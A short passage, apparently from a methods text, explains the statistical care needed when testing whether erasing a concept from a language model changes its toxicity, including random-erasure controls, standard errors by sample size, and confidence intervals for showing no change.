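The control makes the test harder to pass. If random erasure lowered the toxicity probability to 0.22, it would leave only 0.06 of the fall unexplained. That difference is 3.4 standard errors with separate sets of 1,000 prompts, but only 1.1 with sets of 100. The effect also varies from one random edit to another, and adding prompts doesn't reduce that variation, so a researcher needs many random edits as well as many prompts.

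Showing that avoidance survived erasure takes even more care, because a small experiment can easily miss a change. If the measured toxicity probability were 0.25 both before and after erasure, with 1,000 separate prompts each time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.04, so the edit could still have made toxic output about four percentage points more common.
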